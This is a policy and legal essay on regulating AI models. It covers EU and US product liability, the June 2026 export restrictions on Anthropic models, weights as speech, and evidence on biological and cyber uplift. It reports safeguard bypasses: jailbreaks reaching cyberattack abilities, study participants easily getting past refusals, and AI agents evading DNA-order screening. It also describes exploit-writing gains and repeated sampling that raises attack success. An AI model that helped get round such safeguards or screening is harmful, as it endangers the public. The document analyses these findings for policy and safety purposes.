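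The explosives regulation suggests a fifth feature, whether a supplier can offer a safer version that is still useful. Twelve per cent hydrogen peroxide is enough for many household jobs. Filters such as those on Claude Fable 5.2 are meant to do something similar for models. A developer could give verified security researchers fuller access, as chemical suppliers do for businesses. But filtering requests is less exact than measuring a chemical's concentration, because a filter relies on the wording of a request and may block a student or miss a criminal. The method also fails for open-weight models, since anyone who holds the weights can remove the filter. The supplier can't limit quantities either, because one download can be copied any number of times.

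### The stronger version of the claim

The law does regulate other products before they reach the user, and the engine, which Mensch chose as his example, is one of the clearest counterexamples to the claim that it doesn't. His side could argue more convincingly that lawmakers regulate few tools as general as a language model in this way, and that an engine has a known function for regulators to test.

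The second half of this is correct for aircraft engines, so engine certification can't be copied for models. The first half is wrong about chemicals but closer to right about tools for handling information. Apart from encryption and advanced chips, which governments controlled mainly through export rules, the law rarely restricts such a tool because of what its users might deliberately do with it. Most software rules deal with faults. A duty to test language models for their usefulness to criminals would therefore be unusual, though the rules on chemical precursors follow the same logic.

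Lack of precedent is a reason for caution, but it isn't conclusive. The first lawmakers to require certification of aircraft engines had no precedent for it either.

The most useful practice to borrow from aviation may be that engine manufacturers state their assumptions. A model developer could test its model with a filter running and state in its documentation that the results depend on that filter. A downstream developer that left the filter out would then know that the results no longer applied and that it had to test its own setup.

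## Whether access to a model is a product in law

American aviation law defines "product" to include aircraft engines. No single definition covers access to an AI model, because EU market law, liability law and American export law each have their own test for whether it is a product, with different consequences for the developer.

### Supply under the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer's duties depend on whether it supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, with or without a fee, not on whether the model is a product. The Act's definition of such a model applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market" (European Union, 2024), so API access counts.

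Under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law, a developer that puts its own model into its own system and offers that system in the EU counts as having placed the model on the market too. OpenAI could therefore close its API, sell only ChatGPT, and still have to meet the duties that apply to the GPT model inside it.

The authorities can enforce these duties before anyone is hurt, but people who are injured have to rely on liability law for compensation.

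### Defective software in Europe

Most injury claims require proof that somebody was careless, but a product liability claim only requires proof that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The EU's first product liability directive, from 1985, defines products as movable goods and electricity, which left lawyers arguing about whether software counted.

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes software a product "irrespective of the mode of its supply or usage", even if customers only reach it over a network. It treats software developers as manufacturers and gives the providers of AI systems as an example. A model behind an API seems to count as a product too, although the example doesn't mention providers of models.

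Information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who did so suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a health chatbot told a patient to take ten times the correct dose, its maker could compare the answer to the newspaper column, while the patient could reply that the software had malfunctioned. The patient's argument seems stronger, since a language model's main function is to produce text. But no court has yet applied the new rules to such a case.

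The directive also covers the makers of components, including software, so European liability law can apply to both a model and the application built on it. If a fault in the model made the health chatbot defective, the patient could sue the firm that built the chatbot, the model's developer, or both. The developer would not be liable if the fault came from the chatbot's design or from instructions the firm had given the developer.

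Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. If a company then builds the software into a commercial product, that company, not the original maker, is liable for defects. A student who publishes a small model as a hobby should be exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large company that gives away model weights to attract customers to its hosting service.

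The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand would be liable without fault if the agent injured someone, but not if it only lost their money. Applicants rejected by a biased hiring tool cannot claim compensation under the directive either.

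Model developers may also have a defence that matters more for AI than for most goods. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, and a developer might argue this about a dangerous tendency that no known test could have revealed. Countries may depart from the defence under certain conditions. Finland will continue to exclude it and Germany will mostly keep it, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). To help claimants, courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

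The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It originally said 9 December, which would have left products launched that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May. A model already on sale by 8 December probably stays under the old rules unless its developer substantially changes it. Under the new rules, a manufacturer can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates for as long as it controls the software (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

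Many countries will probably miss the deadline for writing the directive into national law. By late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an earlier stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), bringing the total to at least four of 27. In Austria, Januschewsky found on 4 December that the government had not yet put a bill before parliament. The delay matters because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until Austria passes its law, a person injured there would have to rely on the older law, though judges must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

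The European Commission also proposed a separate directive to help people prove fault in cases about AI, but withdrew it in 2025. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament are divided over whether to bring such rules back.

### Garcia and the suits against OpenAI

American product liability is mostly state law, and judges disagree about whether it covers software. One court has treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product. In litigation over social media and teenagers, a federal judge in California treated some design features of the platforms as products. A California state judge held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims proceed.

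The first major ruling on a chatbot came in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her suit and held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

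Garcia had also sued Google, where Character's founders had worked on the underlying technology. The judge allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that it had helped to integrate its models into the app. This claim was the part of the case most relevant to the dispute over models and applications, since Google's technology had reached users through another company's product. But the judge decided only that the claims could go ahead, assuming for that purpose that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury tested the allegations.

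Other families have sued OpenAI in California. *Raine* (August 2025) and *Shamblin* (November 2025) concern users who killed themselves after conversations with ChatGPT. In a third suit (December 2025), the estate of a woman killed by her son alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions about her. In *Raine*, OpenAI answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for effects on mental health, and had taken reasonable steps to protect users. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the model inside it, so a court can decide these suits without ruling on whether a model alone is a product. A suit against OpenAI over an application that another firm built through the API would be a better test of that question.

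### The limits of product liability

Ketan Ramakrishnan, who with Dean Ball proposed regulating developers as companies, is open to calling models products (Ramakrishnan, 2026). But in that paper, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, he thinks the label would leave large gaps in liability because product liability applies only to a sale or another commercial distribution.

Several of his examples involve no commercial distribution at all:

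- A developer guards its weights badly, and an employee steals the model and uses it to kill people.
- A developer decides that a model is too dangerous to sell, but gives a copy to an outside tester without checking the tester's security, and a criminal inside that organisation misuses it.
- A developer uses an unreleased model as an online sales agent. The agent encourages a man's psychotic delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother.

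It is harder to say whether product liability law covers models released for free. It arguably applies if a company publishes the weights to gain a commercial advantage, but almost certainly doesn't if the company has no commercial motive, however badly it tested the model.

Courts could stretch product liability to cover free releases. But product liability extends to everyone in the chain of distribution, so a hobbyist who built a free application on a defective open model could become liable along with the model's developer. Courts would then have to invent an exception for hobbyists, and each exception would make the law less predictable.

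All of these cases could fall under negligence, which rests on a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure others, whether or not the company sold anything. The injured brother could argue that the developer should have tested its sales agent on people with delusions, and the victims of the theft could argue that the developer should have guarded its weights better.

Ramakrishnan also thinks the product label could mislead juries. A standard instruction in California asks jurors to weigh the benefits of a product's design against its risks, and to consider whether a safer design was feasible. That test works for a system prompt that tells a model to please the user no matter what, because someone wrote the prompt. But the model's weights come from an automated search during training, so the real complaint may be that the developer tested too little. And if a human reviewer ignored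 warnings that a customer was planning a cyberattack, the company would have been careless without having designed the model badly.

Product liability has also historically focused on the buyer. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the manufacturer of the fertiliser the bomber had used. A federal appeals court rejected their claim that the fertiliser was defectively designed, partly because they couldn't show that it was less safe than a farmer would expect. By the same reasoning, someone injured by malware that a criminal wrote with an AI model could lose a product liability case because the model worked as its user expected. Negligence law, by contrast, considers everyone the developer could foreseeably injure.

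The argument about gaps is stronger than the one about juries because it follows from the definition of product liability and doesn't depend on a prediction about jurors. Catherine Sharkey, the best-known defender of product liability for AI, points out that lawyers can use a developer's choices about data and testing as evidence in a product claim. Many states also let an injured person bring both kinds of claim. Ramakrishnan replies that one claim can still distort how jurors judge the other, but nobody yet knows how jurors will treat AI developers.

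Negligence has its own weakness, because the injured person must show what the developer should have done differently. Ramakrishnan would relax this requirement when a model does something that would be a serious wrong or a crime if a person did it. The case could then go to a jury without further evidence of the developer's carelessness. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, would go further and hold developers liable for some harms even if they had taken every reasonable precaution.

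Either kind of liability can discourage developers from investigating risks. If a company tests its model and finds a danger, its opponents can use the results in court, and knowingly ignoring the danger can lead to punitive damages. Liability can also give a company an incentive to release its model in a riskier way. To use invented figures, suppose someone uses a model in a cyberattack that causes $100 million of damage. If the developer's API logs give the victims a 60% chance of proving which model the attacker used, the developer's expected liability is up to $60 million. If the developer had published the weights instead, and the victims' chance of proof were only 5%, its expected liability would be up to $5 million. Under negligence, the riskier choice would count against the developer in court, which partly offsets this incentive.

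Ramakrishnan concludes that regulation in advance is urgently needed, in which a public authority or neutral experts check that developers investigate and reduce risks. The need for these checks is a better argument for regulating models than their legal classification, because a lawsuit can't force a company to look for a danger before anyone has been hurt.

### When the United States called access an export

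In June 2026, the American government restricted two models by treating access to them as an export. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, or to give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Ten days earlier, an executive order had created a voluntary process for cooperating on the release of advanced models.

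An American company's warning to senior officials led to the letter, according to public reports cited in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company said researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards that gave access to the models' cyberattack abilities. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other AI models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

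The order was aimed at foreign persons, but Anthropic said it couldn't block only them at such short notice, so it disabled both models for all users worldwide, including its American customers.

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a group of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The second letter exempted no one from the requirement for Fable 5. The department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the models the next day. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, describes the wider American process for releasing models as a de facto licensing system.

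Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers. Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented. One rule the letter cited concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered citizens of every foreign country.

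Whether the letter was lawful depended heavily on whether giving someone access to a model on Anthropic's servers counts as "exporting" it. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". Fable users send requests and receive answers without seeing the weights or the source code.

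The Commerce Department had previously taken a narrower view. According to Mayer Brown's summary, its export bureau issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 holding that remote use of cloud software was not an export unless technology or source code was transferred. Companies across the industry relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when the letter arrived. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as further evidence that the bureau lacked this power, though legislators sometimes propose bills to clarify a power that already exists.

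The government could reply that access lets foreign competitors copy a model's abilities through distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unpersuasive, because ordinary software poses a similar problem. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the machine-readable version, but giving object code to a foreigner in the United States still doesn't count as an export. Distillation also takes far more questions than an ordinary customer asks, so a limit on suspicious bulk use would address it more precisely.

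The government's better argument is that remote access undermines the purpose of export controls, because a foreign spy who uses an API to find flaws in American software gets much of the benefit of the model without holding a copy. This is a good reason for Congress to regulate remote access, but it doesn't show that Congress had already done so. Mayer Brown also questions whether the model itself was controlled technology. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter named no such item.

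Legion LegalTech, an American Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The order's withdrawal a week later probably left the court with little to decide, so the legal question remains open for the next model.

### Whether weights are speech

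Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials, which one American sanctions law protects from government control. The First Amendment's protection of free speech underlies this argument. If model weights are speech, a law that requires a licence to publish them is a prior restraint, because it requires official permission before speaking. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints.

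The closest precedent comes from export controls on encryption. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed a licence. In 1996 a federal court agreed with him that source code was speech, because programmers use it to communicate ideas. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, note that the appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, which gives instructions to a machine, and that the case never became binding precedent.

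Weights look more like object code, since nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what the developer thinks. Mark and Scher therefore expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, also sees weights mainly as instructions for machines. An essay in Lawfare argues instead that language models are models of human expression and so have a claim to be "pure speech". But a model made from speech doesn't necessarily communicate anything. The claim is more persuasive when a researcher publishes weights so that others can study them.

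Several lawyers take a middle position. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* compares AI systems to tools for composing or transmitting speech, which receive some protection but less than speech itself. The law professor Peter Salib reaches a similar conclusion about model output, and compares regulating AI to regulating loudspeakers. On this view, the government could much more easily require tests of a model's ability to attack computer networks than forbid the model to criticise the president.

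A company that sells access through an API doesn't publish its weights, so its free-speech argument would have to rest mainly on the model's answers. The judge in *Garcia* was not ready to treat such answers as speech, and wrote, "Defendants fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech." TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), by a think tank that opposes much technology regulation, says her statement defies law and logic.

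Even if weights are speech, licensing could be lawful. Mark and Scher expect courts to permit a system of approval before release if it includes safeguards for the developer. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court set out such safeguards by requiring the censor to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow prompt review by a judge. Vagle thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

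This is good advice whatever the courts decide, because deadlines and a right of appeal also protect developers from arbitrary decisions. The letter of 12 June had few such protections. It took effect immediately, and the government did not publish it or explain to the public what Anthropic would have to fix.

### What the label can settle

The law treats an AI model differently depending on whether the company sells access through an API, releases the model as a free download, or keeps it in-house, even though its ability to write malware is the same in each case.

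| Body of law | Paid API access | Free publication of weights | Internal use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered if in the course of business | Mostly outside |
| EU product liability | Covered, it seems | Covered only if commercial | Outside |
| US product liability | Unsettled | Doubtful without a commercial motive | Outside |
| US negligence | Covered | Covered | Covered |
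| US export control | Disputed | Largely exempt once public | Covered if foreign staff receive the weights |

These legal differences don't match how much danger a model poses. American export law largely exempts software that anyone can obtain, so it has the least power over open-weight models, which their developers can never recall. Yet the government used that law to shut down two models that Anthropic could monitor and correct on its own servers.

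Whether the law treats access to a model as a product still determines which authority can act without a new law, what an injured person has to prove, and what procedure the government must follow. People who said in 2023 that a model was only a component were partly making a claim about existing law. The EU has since addressed that claim by covering models in the AI Act and software components in its liability rules.

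But legislators can change a definition whenever they have a good reason, so the definition can't itself justify regulation. If Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, the government could lawfully control access to Fable as an export. It would still have to show that Fable gave foreign attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, and that the benefit of keeping it from them outweighed the harm to everyone else who used it.

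## Whether the danger lies in the model or in its use

The case for controlling access to a model such as Fable depends on its marginal risk, which is the difference between two situations:

marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds

Suppose ten groups try a certain kind of attack each decade, each group has a 1% chance of success, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. The expected harm is 100 deaths a decade. A model that raises the chance of success to 1.4% adds 40 deaths. If the model also leads five more groups to try, the expected harm rises to 210 deaths, so the model's marginal risk is 110 deaths a decade.

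Most experiments measure only uplift, the researchers' term for the change in the chance of success or in some step towards it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the term also covers beneficial gains in ability. Uplift becomes a risk only when the task is dangerous and somebody wants to carry it out.

The answer also depends on what "without the model" means. Most studies compare using a model with using the internet. A developer may prefer to compare its new model with models already available, which is fair if attackers could use those instead. But small increases in risk can add up to a large one that no single comparison shows. If each of five releases makes an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the release before, the chance of success ends up 61% higher than at the start.

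### What would show that a model supplies the ability

The best evidence comes from controlled comparisons, in which researchers give two similar groups the same task and let only one group use the model. Such studies are expensive, and they use harmless substitutes for the dangerous task. A cheaper method is to ask the model expert-level questions and compare its answers with those of specialists. This shows how accurate the answers are, but not whether a beginner could use them or could have found them in a textbook. Records of misuse involve real criminals, but nobody knows what they would have managed without the model.

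These methods can give quite different answers. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased model and others used only a search engine. Specialists then scored the plans without knowing which writers had used the model. The researchers counted uplift as "material" if using the model raised scores by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, both for people who wrote a plan from scratch and for people who revised an earlier one.

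The specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of cases in biology and 69% in chemistry, and all four fields exceeded the study's threshold of 10%. But in the comparison with a search engine, only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Testing the model's knowledge alone would therefore have given cause for concern in all four fields instead of one. The developers then retrained the model and updated its filters, and it no longer crossed the thresholds in a second round of tests. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are specialists' estimates of what would have worked.

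### Biology

The largest trial in a physical laboratory found no clear effect from giving beginners access to AI models (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). In the summer of 2025, 153 beginners spent up to eight weeks working without a teacher on tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use the internet alone, and the other half to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

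Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed the core sequence (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 who also had models (5.2%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean models made success less likely, to 2.62. People with models also tended to get through more steps before failing. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

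The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the model doubled the odds of success. Its result is stronger evidence against a very large effect than against any effect. Participants also received a working laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

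Beginners gain much more from models when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study's best-known result, that beginners with models were "4.16 times more accurate", is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of roughly 3.5.

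Beginners using models beat specialists working without them on three of the four tests that both groups took, although the specialists had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often scored higher than beginners using them. Nearly 90% of participants reported no difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. But the study was small, and only ten people answered the questions in six of the eight sets.

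One of the eight comparisons showed no benefit from using models. For a long virology problem, the researchers gave everyone the scientific paper that described the method, and the group without models scored slightly higher (0.58 against 0.53). Zhang and colleagues think the paper spared participants the work of finding the method. If so, models help partly by speeding up the search through published knowledge. A mistake in the instructions to participants makes this result less certain.

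Government tests support Zhang's findings. In a study described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), non-experts wrote instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds (range 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible version as those with only the internet. The institute also says that beginners with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that the heaviest users were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures for this, and Hong and colleagues found no such link between use and success in growing cells.

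The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It also reports that, in tests, AI agents outperformed the median expert at evading the checks DNA suppliers make on orders. This result supports Wang and colleagues' warning that AI could weaken controls on biological materials.

So by 2025 models gave beginners better help with planning and analysis than the internet did, but nobody had shown that models enabled beginners to do the laboratory work. The participants used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, which are far weaker than those on sale in December 2026, so even the null result is weak evidence about current models. All these studies also concentrated on people with little training. Trained biologists need less help with laboratory technique and may be better at spotting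 a model's mistakes, so models could affect their work quite differently.

### Cyber security

A person still has to do the experiment when a model gives advice about a virus, but a model that writes an attack on a computer can also run it and see whether it works. Models have improved correspondingly fast at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in late 2023 and about half in 2025. That year it also tested the first model to complete a task that would normally require a human with more than ten years' experience.

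Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its hacking abilities. Sceptics suspected exaggeration. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examined the public evidence and treated finding a flaw in software separately from developing an exploit, which is a way to use the flaw. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

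The gain in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, as companies searched their own software with Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the AI tools used before. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms overall and a better sense of which flaws mattered.

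If older and freely available models can already find most flaws, keeping a new model from the public does little to stop attackers from finding them. Restricting its ability to write exploits could still allow more time to fix the flaws. Mythos 5, which the American government briefly restricted in June, improved only modestly on the Preview version, according to Epoch AI.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model also improved significantly on simulated attacks that require a sequence of steps, where the institute had found models weak only months earlier. On 1 December 2026, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two models had solved the institute's hardest hacking exercise, which had no deliberately planted flaw. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the same day with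 a warning to all organisations, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

A week earlier, the NCSC had reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers had used more ordinary tools, combining software designed for testing a company's defences with cheap open models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. The agency said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave a typical attacker no new capability.

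The formula for expected harm suggests that the models still added risk. An attacker who can target ten times as many companies does roughly ten times the damage, even if the chance of breaking into each one stays the same. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expected AI to change the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks but not the attackers' goals.

The records of misuse are incomplete, though. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that early in November officials had seen a surge in newly discovered flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya writes in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic's records of misuse contain evidence that models let unskilled attackers work at the level of much more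 capable ones. But Anthropic can see only what people do with its own models, and the best attackers may avoid those models to keep Anthropic from seeing what they do.

The ability may not stay with a few companies for long. In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap still holds, by about the summer of 2027 anyone could download a model that can solve the institute's hardest exercise.

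### Whether safety is a property of the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers whom Ng credited with the idea that safety belongs to applications, made the argument in "AI safety is not a model property," published in their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*, in March 2024. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may contain only a reminder of a deadline and a request to click, which a real colleague could also send. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so the model could avoid writing phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails.

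Narayanan and Kapoor applied the same reasoning to biology. Most of a bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of never helping a bioterrorist. Propaganda poses a similar problem, because a true news summary can mislead when someone else adds false context. They therefore wanted to place most defences where attacks arrive, using tools such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

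They allowed a few exceptions, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. They first included intimate images made without consent, but removed this example after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person consented. They also said the argument applied mainly to misuse, and less strongly to bias and accidents.

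Later evidence supports the part about intentions. Reflection AI, an American developer, trained its open-weight model Beam to refuse dangerous requests. According to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests but complies with only 81.5% of harmless ones. The UK AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, although for biological questions this took ten minutes of work on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

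Later evidence gives less support to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that models add little risk. They wrote that instructions for making pathogens were readily available online and that the hard part was the physical work. Hong's trial is consistent with the claim about physical work. But Zhang's study and the UK government's show that models help beginners more than the internet does, even with information that is in principle public. On cyber security, Narayanan and Kapoor judged the marginal risk of open models low because they were considering automated detection of flaws. Epoch AI's review found a large improvement in writing exploits, though it too was uncertain about the gain in detection.

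Their argument is weakest where it moves from a model's safety to its ability. Whether writing an exploit is harmful depends on who asked for it and why, but a model's ability to write one does not. A model that can't write exploits poses no danger of this kind, whoever uses it.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly accepted this. They wanted experts to keep attacking models to give early warning of what criminals would soon be able to do, with outsiders leading the work. A developer has a reason not to look for abilities it cannot prevent people from misusing, because if it found one, it would have to admit it was releasing the model anyway. A law requiring independent tests for particular abilities would therefore fit their essay quite well. One reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, rejected blanket statements in either direction and argued that some precautions belong in the model and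 others in the system or the setting where people use it.

### Gains outside the model

Even a test of ability has to make assumptions about the tools and time users will have. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three main sources of improvement other than better training.

The first is longer running time. Besides reasoning for longer, as o1 does, a model can try the same problem many times. With one such method, a small open model with 4 billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. Suppose a model produces a working exploit in 2% of attempts. An evaluator who allows ten attempts has an 18% chance of seeing one. An attacker who pays for 100 attempts has a much better chance:

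1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87, or 87%

This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker can easily tell which one worked. That is often true of an exploit, but rarely of a laboratory procedure that takes weeks.

Software added to a model is another source of capability. Google's Big Sleep connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, which is a tool for examining a program as it runs. It was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw. The UK AI Security Institute improved the instructions and tools around one leading model and raised its success on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved version needed only about 13% as many tokens as the original to reach a 25% success rate. Such software costs little compared with training a model, and anyone can copy a good design once it is public.

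Finally, a user may have assets the developer lacks, such as classified data or a collection of undisclosed software flaws. Few people outside governments have them, and developers can hardly test for their effect. Goemans and colleagues also expect gains from robots, models that keep learning after release, and large numbers of interacting AI agents.

A test before release shows the least that people will be able to do with a model, and the result can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Goemans and colleagues would ask what someone with a given budget could get out of the model in a given time, instead of "what is the model capable of". They want developers to watch for new techniques for getting more out of models, and to retest released models when one appears. Companies that build products on a model would run their own tests on the few that add greatly to its abilities,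 such as advanced coding agents, but would not need to test a language-learning app.

One objection is that the model still limits what products built on it can do. Big Sleep and most other impressive examples relied on models at or near the frontier, and no added software would have enabled GPT-2 to hack. Goemans and colleagues agree that models remain important but argue that cheap improvements let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the highest level stays the same. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which might gain if regulators turned their attention to other companies, but they want these measures in addition to rules for models.

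Their findings do little to support regulating only applications. A criminal who connects an open model to hacking software, like the attackers the NCSC described, never puts a product on the market, so an application-level rule aimed at sellers would not cover him. Fraud and hacking laws would, but they are usually enforced after the attack.

### Sorting the harms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), divides the risks of the most advanced models into deliberate misuse, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. These categories describe how a harm comes about, but they don't always show whether it began in the model. A malfunction, for example, can start in the model or in the software around it.

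*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) makes a distinction similar to the one at issue in the dispute over regulation. In downstream safety, engineers assess a system in its setting, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather. Upstream safety concerns dangers that don't depend on one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

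A simple way to sort actual cases is to imagine changing the model and the application separately. The harm comes from the model if a different model would prevent it but a different application would not, and from the application if the reverse is true. If either change would prevent it, both contributed.

| Harm | Different model, same application | Same model, different application | Where it comes from |
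|---|---|---|---|
| A model writes a working exploit for an attacker | Prevented, if the model is weaker | Continues in any product that passes on the request | Model |
| An insurer's chatbot quotes a policy that expired last year, because nobody updated its documents | Continues | Prevented, if the documents are current | Application |
| A coding agent misreads an instruction and deletes a customer's files | Prevented, if the model reads it correctly | Prevented, if deletion needs a person's approval | Both |
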